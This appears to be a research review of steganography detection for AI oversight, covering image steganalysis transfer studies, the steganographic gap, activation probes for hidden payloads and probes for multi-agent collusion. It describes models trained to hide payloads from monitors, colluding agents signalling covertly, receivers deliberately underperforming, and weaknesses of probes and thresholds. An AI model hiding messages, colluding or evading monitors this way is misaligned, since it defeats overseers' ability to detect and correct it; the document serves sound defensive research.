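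These figures somewhat overstate how well a supervisor would do. The researchers picked the best of nine detectors at each sample size after seeing the results, whereas a supervisor has to choose one in advance or combine them. Averaging could make a bad choice worse, because it also strengthens a score that points the wrong way. If the scores follow bell curves and the documents are independent, a detector with an AUROC of 0.35 on one document would have an AUROC of about 0.11 on the average of ten, or about 0.89 if its scores were reversed.

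Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that teachers, conference organisers and online platforms often hold many texts by the same person. A developer monitoring a model usually has far more. But every document in the researchers' machine-written batches came from a machine, whereas a sender need not put a payload in every message. If only one message in ten carries a payload, the average score shifts by a tenth as much, and the developer needs roughly a hundred times as many messages to detect the shift equally well.

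## Experiments with image steganography and unfamiliar encodings

Researchers in steganalysis, the detection of hidden data in media, have been testing detectors against evasive senders for longer than anyone else, mostly with photographs. Unlike the texts in the previous section, their pictures contain a payload that a receiver can extract.

An image detector may miss a payload because the sender tuned the images against another detector and the tuning carried over. It can also miss a payload because it has never seen the encoding before, even if nobody tried to evade detection. A low detection rate alone can't distinguish these cases, and only the first is transfer.

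### Pictures tuned against a neural network

Older detectors of hidden messages in images relied on thousands of hand-designed statistics. According to *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (Chaumont, 2019), the first neural network to come close to their performance appeared in 2015. By 2018, researchers were adjusting images that carried hidden messages to evade detection by neural networks.

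Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, started with a standard method of hiding data in JPEG photographs and tuned its output against one neural network, which corresponds to the overseer. They also tested the pictures on two detectors that were not used in the tuning, one based on 17,000 hand-designed statistics and the other on 8,000. They then trained fresh copies of all three detectors on examples of the tuned pictures.

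The table shows error rates at the second-largest of five payload sizes. Each error rate is the average of the false-positive rate and the share of payload-carrying pictures the detector missed, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Ordinary payload-carrying pictures | Tuned pictures | Tuned pictures, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted neural network | 18.1% | 58.5% | 25.8% |
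| Untargeted, 17,000 statistics | 30.4% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| Untargeted, 8,000 statistics | 36.2% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

The targeted network missed 99.6% of the tuned pictures while still flagging 17.5% of clean ones, which is worse than chance. The two untargeted detectors declined much less. The gap between detection rate and false-positive rate shrank by about a quarter for the larger one, from 39 to 29 percentage points, and by about a seventh for the smaller one, from 28 to 24. The larger detector's gap shrank by 23% to 29% at all five payload sizes. With 100,000 test photographs, these changes are far too big to be sampling noise.

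Tang and colleagues suggested that resisting such a powerful network may implicitly preserve the statistics of clean pictures, which would also weaken other detectors. They had some evidence, since the distance between clean and payload-carrying pictures, measured on the 17,000 statistics, fell by 21% even though tuning altered slightly more of each picture. Their suggestion is close to the general-skill hypothesis and to the earlier argument that a sender can satisfy a broad enough overseer only by approaching the cover distribution. But one of the weakened detectors uses the same statistics, so the measurement provides little evidence about detectors that measure something else.

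Retraining the neural network removed about 80% of the error that tuning had added, so most of its failure came from having learned on the wrong examples. Tuning had added much less error for the two untargeted detectors, and retraining removed only about a fifth of it for the larger one and a tenth for the other. Most of their loss therefore seems to have occurred because tuning really did reduce the differences they measure.

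The retrained network also did slightly worse than before, with an error of 25.8% compared with 18.7% for a network of the same design trained and tested on ordinary payload-carrying pictures. Tuning had thus made the hidden messages much harder for one particular network to detect and slightly harder for all three kinds of detector.

Heavier tuning didn't increase that improvement. In a separate test with three fixed levels of tuning, the targeted network's error rose from 33% at the lightest level to 57% at the heaviest, while a retrained network's error fell from 23% to 19%, back to its level for ordinary payload-carrying pictures. The extra tuning against the targeted network had made the pictures easier for a retrained one to detect, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

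### Complete evasion without concealment

The other 2018 study found that evasion transferred much better but the messages were much less well concealed. In *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2018) tuned images against one neural network and tested them on a detector that used hand-designed statistics. A detector trained on ordinary examples had an error rate of around 50% on the tuned images, no better than guessing. Training it on tuned examples made its error rate far lower, and lower than for untuned images.

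By the definition used here, evasion transferred completely to the second detector. But on a small sample of 100 pictures, Ma and colleagues found that tuning increased the statistical distance from clean pictures by 30%, whereas Tang and colleagues had measured a decrease. A sender can therefore evade a held-out detector of a different design while making the pictures easier to tell from clean ones overall.

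The hand-designed detector was trained on the same pictures as the targeted network, which may have exaggerated the transfer. The controls described earlier are meant to prevent this overlap.

Ma and colleagues then revised the tuning objective, and the result changed. Networks trained on the new pictures had error rates of 27% to 32%, compared with 21% to 24% for ordinary payload-carrying pictures. Whether tuning improves concealment can therefore depend on what it rewards as well as on which detector supplies the score, so a reinforcement-learning experiment with one reward formula may not predict the result with another.

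### Repeated rounds

Tang and colleagues also had the sender and detector take turns for five rounds. In each round, the sender tuned its pictures against the current detector, and the researchers then trained a fresh detector on the results. The current detector's error stayed between 58% and 62%, while the fresh detector's was between 23% and 26% and was lowest in the last round.

Five rounds of tuning did not make the pictures any harder for a newly trained detector to catch. Retraining did not protect the detector for long either, because the next round of tuning defeated it again. Tang and colleagues concluded that the side that moves last, knowing what the other has done, has a great advantage.

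Chaumont distinguishes situations by which side adapts last. The sender can change its strategy after a detector screens messages as they arrive, whereas an analyst examining a stored collection can adapt to it. A developer who freezes a trained sender and then builds a detector for its messages is in the analyst's position. A fixed overseer in the training loop is in the weaker position of the screening detector, because the sender can adapt to it.

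### How the targeted detector affects transfer

The 2018 studies each tuned against one network design. *Natias* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three, which gives part of a transfer matrix. The table shows how accurately each detector distinguished clean pictures from those with hidden messages after an existing tuning method had targeted one of the networks. Chance accuracy is 50%, and the targeted network is in bold.

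| Targeted network | SRNet | CovNet | LWENet | SiaStegNet | SRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRNet | **48.4%** | 83.3% | 83.4% | 79.6% | 69.5% |
| CovNet | 76.4% | **48.5%** | 79.4% | 77.1% | 69.3% |
| LWENet | 75.8% | 78.3% | **50.7%** | 76.8% | 69.9% |

The first four detectors are neural networks, and SRM uses hand-designed statistics. Accuracy fell to about chance for all three targeted networks but stayed well above it for every untargeted detector. Comparisons are fairest within a column, because the detectors differ in how well they detect untuned pictures. CovNet, for example, was right 83.3% of the time on pictures tuned against SRNet and 78.3% on those tuned against LWENet.

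Pictures tuned against SRNet were the least successful at evading the other networks. Fan and colleagues consider SRNet the weakest of the networks and infer that it relies on features that matter less to stronger ones. This fits the idea that evasion learned against a narrow overseer transfers poorly to others, although evidence from three targets is only suggestive. The choice of target made almost no difference to the results against SRM.

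Fan and colleagues also developed a method to improve transfer. Compared with the existing method, it lowered the untargeted detectors' accuracy by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 points, depending on the target and the payload. These detectors were still far more accurate than the targeted one. A sender that trains against a single overseer is not trying to make its encoding transfer to other detectors.

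### Detectors and unfamiliar encodings

A detector trained on examples learns what distinguishes those examples. Steganalysts call it "mismatch" when the test material comes from a different distribution than the training material. In cover-source mismatch, the ordinary material has changed, perhaps because the photographs come from another camera or have a different resolution. In stego mismatch, the hidden part has changed because the sender uses another encoding or a payload of a different size. Chaumont attributes the resulting drop in performance to a lack of similar examples in training, rather than to an inability of the learning algorithms to generalise.

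In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these losses for eight detectors, twelve hiding methods and two collections of photographs. They reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of flagged pictures that carry a payload. When half the pictures are clean, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67. The two best detectors usually scored above 0.95 when training and test conditions matched. The table gives some of the worst results when they differed, with the hiding methods in brackets.

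| What changed after training | Detector | F1, matched | F1, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of photographs (DS) | StegNet | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Collection of photographs (HiNet) | SiaStegNet | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Hiding method (StegFormer to DeepMIH) | StegNet | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Hiding method (HiDDeN to FNNS) | SiaStegNet | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The losses vary widely. For two of the hiding methods, most of the neural detectors remained nearly perfect when only the photographs changed. A detector called XuNet, trained on the method CRoSS, also did fairly well on three other methods, scoring 0.86 to 0.88. When trained on the method DS instead, XuNet scored 0.83 on DS but only 0.08 on CRoSS. Changing the payload from pictures to text, or the reverse, hurt detection in most cases. Average scores across these tests ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, depending on the detector.

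CRoSS alters pictures more than any of the other image-hiding methods, and detectors trained on it catch it almost perfectly. Yet StegNet scored 0.01 on CRoSS when trained on StegFormer, a far subtler method. A detector trained to recognise one subtle trace can therefore miss a much larger change of another kind.

Making smaller visible changes to an image doesn't guarantee that a method will evade detection. DeepMIH produced the smallest visible changes of the methods that hide images, but the two best detectors both scored above 0.99 on it when trained on examples.

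F1 depends on the detection threshold, so a score near zero doesn't prove that a detector can't distinguish payload-carrying pictures from clean ones. With equal numbers of each, an F1 of 0.03 means that the detector flagged at most about 3% of the payload-carrying pictures. It might still score them slightly higher than clean ones, in which case a new threshold would restore some of its performance.

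### Cross-domain detection in text

Text detectors have the same problem when they are used on a new topic or platform. The survey by Yan and colleagues includes several designed to work in a different domain from their labelled examples, but it compiles published results without rerunning the detectors under a common protocol. It therefore has no equivalent of the image results of Sun and colleagues, in which the same detectors were tested on each change in turn, and the typical cross-domain loss for text remains uncertain.

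The usual test data also make it hard to apply good results to language models under supervision. Of the 60 detection methods in the survey, 46 use a collection of tweets, 43 use film reviews and 31 use news articles. Yan and colleagues note that these three dated collections are still the only widely used benchmarks. Researchers typically take sentences from a collection as cover text, then prompt a model with the openings of those sentences to write versions that carry the payload.

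In such a test, the clean examples are written by people and the ones carrying a payload by a machine. A detector could do well just by recognising machine writing. If a developer then used it to monitor a language model, where all the text is machine-written, it could flag nearly everything or nothing. Image steganalysts would call this a severe cover-source mismatch.

Detectors based on large language models might handle new topics better, but few exist. Yan and colleagues list five detection methods that can use such models and describe the approach as underexplored. Most methods of generating payload-carrying text can already use them.

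### Telling unfamiliarity from evasion

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on a dozen published encodings, and a sender invents its own encoding while training against a different detector. The held-out classifier catches almost none of the sender's messages. It might have missed this encoding even if the sender hadn't trained against a detector, just as StegNet missed CRoSS, so the result doesn't show that the sender learned to evade detectors in general.

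The control described earlier, a sender trained without an overseer, helps to separate the two explanations. Retraining the held-out classifier, as in the image studies, also helps. After the sender has finished learning, the researcher trains a new copy of the classifier on some of the sender's messages, labelled, and tests it on others. The table gives the most likely reading of each pattern of results.

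| Sender trained without an overseer | Sender trained with one | After retraining on the second sender | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | Missed | Caught | Evasion transferred, but the messages remain detectable |
| Caught | Missed | Missed | The messages became harder for this kind of detector |
| Missed | Missed | Caught | The encoding was unfamiliar, with no evidence of transfer |
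| Missed | Missed | Missed | This detector can't answer the question |

Ma and colleagues' first experiment matches the top row. The untargeted detectors in Tang and colleagues' study showed a mild form of the second row, since they lost little performance and retraining restored hardly any of it. Only the second row supports the general-skill hypothesis, and even then a detector that measures something else might catch the messages. A retrained detector could also fail because it had too few labelled examples, so the researcher should check that the same amount of training works on the sender that had no overseer.

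Training a classifier on many encodings would reduce the problem. Chaumont describes this approach and an alternative in which analysts divide the material into groups and train a separate classifier for each. He also suggests that the best option might be a detector that identifies a mismatch and then either raises an alarm or returns no result. None of these remedies guarantees that a learned encoding will resemble anything in the training set.

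A language model prompted to look for anything odd doesn't need examples of an encoding, so it is less exposed to stego mismatch. But it may fail to notice the encoding, as GPT-5-mini largely did with the supplied encoding in Schulz and colleagues' five-value run. This is another reason to hold out both prompted detectors and detectors trained on examples.

### From pixels to text

Among experiments in which senders hid real payloads, the image experiments support the blind-spot hypothesis most directly. In all three tuning studies, how well the pictures evaded the targeted detector was a poor predictor of how detectable they were after retraining. This pattern doesn't obviously depend on the messages being hidden in images. Hayes and Danezis's freshly trained detectors, described earlier, also did far better than the one in their training loop.

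The amount of transfer is less likely to carry over to language models trained by reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues had access to the targeted network's internal calculations and could tune each picture, starting from a fixed method of hiding data. Such a language model gets only a score and has to learn behavior that works across many messages. It may also be able to change its encoding entirely, which could lead to concealment that works against more detectors, or to an encoding that existing classifiers were never trained on.

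The overseers also differ in strength. Tang and colleagues' suggestion about preserving the statistics of clean pictures depends on a powerful detector, and theirs was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of the method it was meant to detect. An overseer that barely detects an encoding at the start, as in the five-value run, puts much less pressure on the sender to match cover text.

Payload size also limits the comparison. At the smallest payload Tang and colleagues tried, the untargeted detectors already had error rates of 46.5% and 48% before any tuning. A sender that hides a few bits in each message could be similarly hard to detect from the start, and researchers would then have to pool many messages to measure transfer.

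Cover text is also harder to specify than a clean photograph. An image researcher can keep the original of every picture, so the clean and payload-carrying versions differ only in the payload and the changes needed to hide it. A generated message usually has no original. The same model can answer the same prompt without a payload, but the two answers may differ in length, wording and content for reasons unrelated to hiding. A supervisor also sees messages written in response to many different prompts, so a classifier trained on one set of clean messages may misclassify a new task as a new encoding.

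Computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle to retraining. Sun and colleagues needed half an hour or less to train each of their image detectors, and they identify representative examples as the bottleneck. In an experiment, a researcher can produce as many labelled messages as needed by telling the sender when to hide something. A developer who only suspects that a deployed model is hiding messages doesn't know which of its outputs contain them, so can't retrain a detector in the same way.

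## Detectors that examine the receiver's gain or the model's internals

A developer who can't tell from the text which messages carry payloads may still have other evidence. Developers often run the models themselves, so they can observe what a receiver does with a message or inspect the sender's internal calculations as it writes. An encoding that looks completely normal can still help the receiver, and the sender still has to process the payload somewhere to write it into the message.

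If a sender trained against a text overseer also evaded a held-out detector that measures the receiver's gain or examines the sender's internals, that would be much better evidence of a general skill at evasion than evading a second text detector. Two text detectors may miss the same encodings because they examine the same words, and if the encoding is good enough, no text detector can beat chance. By contrast, the overseer's penalty gives the sender no direct reason to change its internals, and the rest of the reward encourages it to help the receiver.

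If a detector that measures the receiver's gain keeps working, that is less informative than if it fails. Even a perfectly secure encoding leaves the gain intact, so the detector could keep working whether or not the sender's text had become harder for every text detector to flag.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues start from the observation that people rarely hide messages for the sake of it. The prisoners want to coordinate an escape, so a hidden message should eventually make a difference to what the receiver does. To measure that difference, the researchers pick a task and compare how well a model does with and without the message:

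**usable information = score with the message − score without it**

The score can be accuracy or any other measure of success. Strictly, each score is the best that a model of the given kind could achieve, and the researchers estimate that score by prompting.

Usable information isn't suspicious in itself, because a clear explanation of a maths problem helps anyone who reads it. The test therefore needs a comparison model that is about as capable as the receiver but doesn't know the encoding. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two models' gains:

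**steganographic gap = receiver's usable information − comparison model's usable information**

Dividing the gap by the receiver's usable information gives the normalised gap:

**normalised gap = 1 − (comparison model's usable information / receiver's usable information)**

A normalised gap of 0 means that both models benefit equally, and 1 means that only the receiver benefits. The gap is negative if the comparison model benefits more.

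Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on the simple task of working out whether a coin shows heads or tails after a series of flips. They used reinforcement learning to train three versions of a model. One reasoned in ordinary words, another used two private codewords, and the third used those two codewords and two more. The researchers treated a model's written reasoning as a message to itself, so the model was both sender and receiver. They then gave that reasoning to a comparison model and asked for an immediate answer.

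Reading its own reasoning raised the four-codeword model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. Reading the same reasoning raised the accuracy of the comparison model, which has two codewords, by 37 points. The gap is 15 points. The comparison model got about 71% of the benefit, so the normalised gap is 0.29 (1 − 0.37/0.52).

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Comparison model | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
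| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Four codewords | Four codewords | About 0 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

The rows with identical models check the method, since a model can't have an advantage over itself. In both the 0.29 and 0.70 rows, the comparison model lacked two codewords, but it gained far more from the reasoning when it had the other two. A tester therefore can't predict the gap by counting the codewords the comparison model lacks. Perhaps a model that has some codewords treats unfamiliar words as possible codewords and infers their meaning from context.

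The gap depends on how useful the payload is, and only indirectly on its size in bits. One hidden bit can produce a large gap if the receiver's decision depends on it, while a long payload that changes no decision produces none. This is almost the reverse of text detection, where short payloads are usually the hardest to find.

### When information travels in the open

In a second experiment, the rules forbade the information, but any reader could pick it up. A model summarised a loan application and then predicted the decision from its summary. In the data, the decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality. The researchers trained the model to use a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy, while the legitimate rule of comparing income with expenses reached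 70%.

With the summary, the trained model and its untrained original both predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time. The trained model gained 11 points from the summary, and the normalised gap of −1 means that the untrained model gained twice as much. This implies that, without the summary, the trained model was right about 77% of the time and the untrained one about 66%. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the tone carried the information openly. The penalty missed it because it covered only explicit mentions, but another reader could still pick it up.

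A zero gap midway through training might not last until the sender is fully trained. The researchers note that in an earlier study of the same task, with substantially more training, the model switched from tone to a private encoding that did produce a positive gap.

The gap can also be zero because neither model uses the information in the text. When the researchers asked for the applicant's nationality instead of the decision, the summary helped neither model, and accuracy stayed at 44% and 46%. The trained model had learned to vary its summaries by nationality, so it could apparently write the signal but not read it when asked.

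The loan task also shows a weakness of comparing gains. A receiver that does well without the message has little to gain from it. If training taught a receiver to guess likely payloads, its measured gain would shrink even though the channel worked as well as before. This is another reason to use random payloads.

### What the test requires

The tester has to be able to intercept a message, replay it separately to the receiver and the comparison model, and evaluate their responses without letting those responses take effect in the real world. The payload also has to affect the receiver's behaviour during the test, because a receiver that stores the information and uses it a week later will show no gain. Anwar and colleagues argue that written reasoning usually meets these conditions, since testers can show it to any model and run the resulting actions in a sandbox.

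The task has to be relevant to the payload, and the tester needs to know the right answers. In one experiment, the researchers partly encoded some reasoning and used the same text for two tasks. The gap stayed near zero when the task was answering the original question, because the encoding left the important numbers readable. It rose sharply when the task was spotting remarks about being tested, so a supervisor who had tried only the original question would have missed the encoding. The researchers suggest using a range of tasks, each aimed at a particular threat.

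Choosing the comparison model is difficult. One that is too weak may fail to use honest content, which creates a positive gap even when nothing is hidden. The gap can also be negative, as it was when the researchers used a small model and encoded only a little of the text, because the text helped the small model more than it helped the receiver. They recommend trying several comparison models. A gap that persists even with very capable ones is better evidence of an encoding.

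A model related to the one that wrote the encoding may also be better at reading it. When a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning, comparison models based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than ones based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that related models may share habits, or that the newer models may have stricter guardrails. Giving the comparison model more time to reason also narrowed the gap on the coin task, because it worked out the codewords more often. Some of the content that seems hidden may therefore be readable with more reasoning.

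A receiver could also spoil the test by deliberately performing badly. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do well, because the receiver would have to match the performance of a comparison model whose identity the tester can keep secret. They have not tested this defence.

Anwar and colleagues also discuss a related test that Anthropic has used to look for encoded reasoning. Anthropic has another model paraphrase a trained model's reasoning, then trains the underlying base model on the original and paraphrased versions. If the base model learns more from the originals, they may contain something that the paraphrasing removed. But the paraphrasing might also remove steps that weren't encoded, or leave an encoding intact, so either result is hard to interpret.

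### Using the gap in a transfer test

An untrained sender conveys almost nothing, so the gap starts near zero and should grow as the sender learns to communicate. The transfer ratio compares falls in detection, so it doesn't suit a measure that normally rises. A researcher could instead compare a sender trained with an overseer to one trained without, at points where their receivers recover equal amounts of information. If the gaps are also equal, the overseer's penalty hasn't made the channel harder for this test to detect.

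The own-encoding run by Schulz and colleagues would be a natural test of the normalised gap, with payload recovery as the task. Their receiver achieved 99% recovery, a gain of 49 points over the 50% expected from guessing. If a comparison model without the description could only guess, the normalised gap would be 1, however innocent the answers looked to GPT-5-mini. This test works because the experimenter knows the payloads. Someone supervising a deployed model usually doesn't, and would have to find a task on which the hidden information affects performance.

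The gap would lose some of its value as a held-out detector if developers trained on it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the same definition could be used as a target to make models harder to monitor. They instead used it to train a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap on the coin task, mainly by making the information usable to the comparison model.

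### Probes that look for the payload

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small, separately trained predictor that uses activations to estimate something about what the model is doing. In a June 2026 study, Westphal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the payload from the sender's activations. If a probe reconstructs the payload better from a suspect model than from an unmodified copy, the suspect model may be preparing to transmit it.

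The researchers fine-tuned five open models to carry 32-bit payloads from their prompts into ordinary-looking answers. The detector judged whole models, not single messages. Its threshold allowed a 5% false-positive rate on the unmodified model, and the researchers flagged a suspect model only if it exceeded the threshold at every layer they checked, because false alarms about honestly fine-tuned models would be harmful. They used two types of probe, a linear one and a small neural network that can also detect non-linear patterns. The table shows the results before any training to evade detection.

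| Model | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Detected | Detected |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Detected | Missed |
| Ministral-8B | Detected | Detected |
| Qwen3-14B | Missed | Detected |
| Phi-4-14B | Detected | Detected |

Each probe type caught four of the five models, and together they caught all five. After Westphal and colleagues trained the models to evade the linear probe, the evasion also worked against the neural-network probe, which was not used in training.

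At most four models provide evidence of transfer, because the neural-network probe had already missed Llama-3.1-8B. Both types of probe worked beforehand in only three models. The two types also differ only in the final predictor. They use the same layers, process the activations in the same way and have the same reconstruction target. As with closely related text detectors, we can infer little from this result about a detector that uses other evidence.

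### Restoring detection with different prompts

The researchers then changed the test prompts but not the models, replacing varied prompts with ones that followed a single sentence template and differed only in topic. Their theory predicted that a payload would be easier to read from the activations when the wording varied less.

Each test used 2,000 prompts, and the share that followed the template rose in steps from an eighth to all of them. The probes reconstructed the payload more accurately as this share increased, and both types again detected all five models.

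The fine-tuned models still transmitted 52% to 77% of payloads without error on the template prompts, depending on the model, compared with 58% to 79% on varied ones. The probes therefore didn't succeed merely because the channel had broken down. Westphal and colleagues also ran the unmodified models on the same prompts, and these remained clearly separate from the fine-tuned ones. This control mattered because, in another test where only the payload changed and the prompt stayed fixed, probes could read a good deal about the payload even from unmodified models. A threshold set on ordinary prompts might therefore have wrongly flagged an unmodified model.

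In the image experiments, retraining a detector on the sender's new output often restored its performance. Here the researchers fitted probes to the models under test from the start, but the probes still failed on varied prompts. If retraining a held-out detector fails, researchers might therefore conclude that the payload has become hard to find, when a different set of test prompts would reveal it.

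Nobody has yet trained a model to also evade probes on the template prompts, so the restored detection may not withstand such training. Westphal and colleagues describe their study as covering one attack and one defence, and note that their theory doesn't limit what a stronger detector with access to all the activations could find.

The probes also need examples with known payloads. A developer can plant test secrets in prompts and check whether a model carries them into its answers. Building such a probe would be much harder for a payload the model makes up itself, such as a plan.

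### Probes that look for collusion

Other probes test for secret coordination between models without identifying what the models are communicating. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of tests for such detectors. In its training scenarios, four copies of a model form a committee, and two of them are prompted to steer the vote while concealing their coordination. The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish the colluders' activations from those of the honest members. They then applied the probe to new tasks without retraining, combining the four agents' scores or activations in five different ways.

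In one task, a simulated blackjack game, one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through messages hidden in ordinary table talk, and the partner adjusted its bets. The pair privately agreed on a new encoding for each of 20 sessions. Language models that read the public conversation couldn't separate these sessions from honest ones without examples. Given examples from the activation probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20. The best activation-based method reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on each of the four open models tested.

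On GPT-OSS-20B, the five methods scored between 0.40 and 0.99. The highest-scoring method, which measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, scored lowest of the five on DeepSeek-R1 32B. A supervisor would have to pick a method before knowing which one would score best.

Results on new scenarios without hidden signalling varied more. The table shows the AUROC of one method, which uses the highest agent score in a group as the group's score.

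| Task | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee votes (training task) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code review | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Software deployment | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Research report | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Blackjack signalling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

On the research task, GPT-OSS-20B's honest groups usually scored higher than its colluding ones. Nobody had trained these agents to evade detection, so the losses reflect mismatch rather than transfer, as in the image experiments.

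Detection could also be weak at strict thresholds even when the AUROC was good. On the new scenarios with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-positive rate of 1%. One method separated the blackjack sessions perfectly, but 20 honest sessions are too few to establish a false-positive rate of 1%, and the true rate could be as high as about 17%.

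Rose and colleagues also tested the probes where nobody had told the agents to collude. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a bug kept them from seeing enough of it, and some approved it anyway. This happened in 229 of 480 rounds, and the agents mentioned an arrangement in writing in only two. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. The researchers caution that some of these approvals may have been poor judgement rather than deliberate collusion.

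### Whether the probes detect collusion or the instruction to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder's prompt contains an instruction to collude, and no honest agent's does. A probe could score well by detecting that instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it. They reused the committee scenarios and added their own code-review task.

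Mohsin and Rahman built a probe using the NARCBench recipe, but it couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. They also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which instead flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It also failed to distinguish the two groups, flagging 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

A new probe, trained on data that included refusers, separated them from colluders with an AUROC of 1.00. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and scored the same replies again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. On the code-review task and on two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The edited context was unlike anything in the probe's training data, which may explain part of the drop.

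In another test, all the agents received the same prompt and could choose whether to join the scheme. A probe trained on these choices separated joiners from refusers on new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98, so the activations contain information about the decision. But even the best version detected only 45% of collusion attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 86% for the probe that relied mostly on the instruction.

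The probes also responded to a goal that no prompt mentioned. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents on earlier colluders' replies, with the instruction removed. The instruction-based probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, but at a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, it flagged 21% to 28% of honest groups. It may also have detected some trace of the fine-tuning data other than the goal.

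Their results also make the comparison with text monitors less one-sided. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the secretly favoured option before the vote, so the discussion gave a reader little evidence of collusion. Much of the probe's advantage came from the instruction's effect on the activations, and the text monitors couldn't see that instruction.

This problem could badly distort a transfer test. In several of the hidden-message experiments, the prompt gives the sender its encoding or asks it to devise one. A probe that recognises such instructions would flag the sender just as often after training as before, however the messages had changed. The researcher would conclude that evasion hadn't transferred, even though the probe had never responded to the encoding. Researchers could detect this mistake by also testing a sender that receives the same instructions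 but sends no payload. The blackjack result is open to similar doubt because those agents were also told to collude, and Mohsin and Rahman did not retest that task.

### Access, thresholds and shared failures

Probes need a model's activations, so in practice using one requires the model's weights or the cooperation of the company that runs it. Rose and colleagues list several settings where this is realistic: companies running their own agents on open models, evaluators testing a model before release, and providers monitoring their own closed models. Customers who can use a closed model only through its provider's interface can't run probes on it. When agents from different companies exchange messages, there may be no single party with access to every agent's activations.

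Measuring the steganographic gap doesn't require access to weights, but it does require control over the receiver, a suitable comparison model, and answers from both, with and without each message. This takes far more work than scoring a text once, so Anwar and colleagues suggest screening with text detectors first and measuring the gap only in cases that need closer study.

Activation-based detectors also need their thresholds checked whenever the task changes. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committee votes to code review, it ranked groups almost perfectly (AUROC 0.994), but its false-positive rate rose from 1% to 2.5%. When they moved a probe from code review to committee votes, the false-positive rate rose to 4%.

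A drop in all agents' scores can look like evasion. The researchers told agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, and told the colluders to try to evade it. At a fixed threshold, the detection rate fell from 87% to 55%. But honest agents' scores also fell, leaving almost no false alarms, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost detection. The colluders were only prompted to evade the probe, and training them against it might have a larger effect.

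Several probes are therefore not independent tests, since they may read the same layers, learn from the same examples or respond to the same instruction. A probe has less in common with a measure of the receiver's gain, because the probe examines how the sender writes a message, while the gain measures how much the message helps the receiver. None of these four studies tested either kind of detector on a sender trained against a fixed judge of suspicious text, so their performance against such a sender remains unmeasured.
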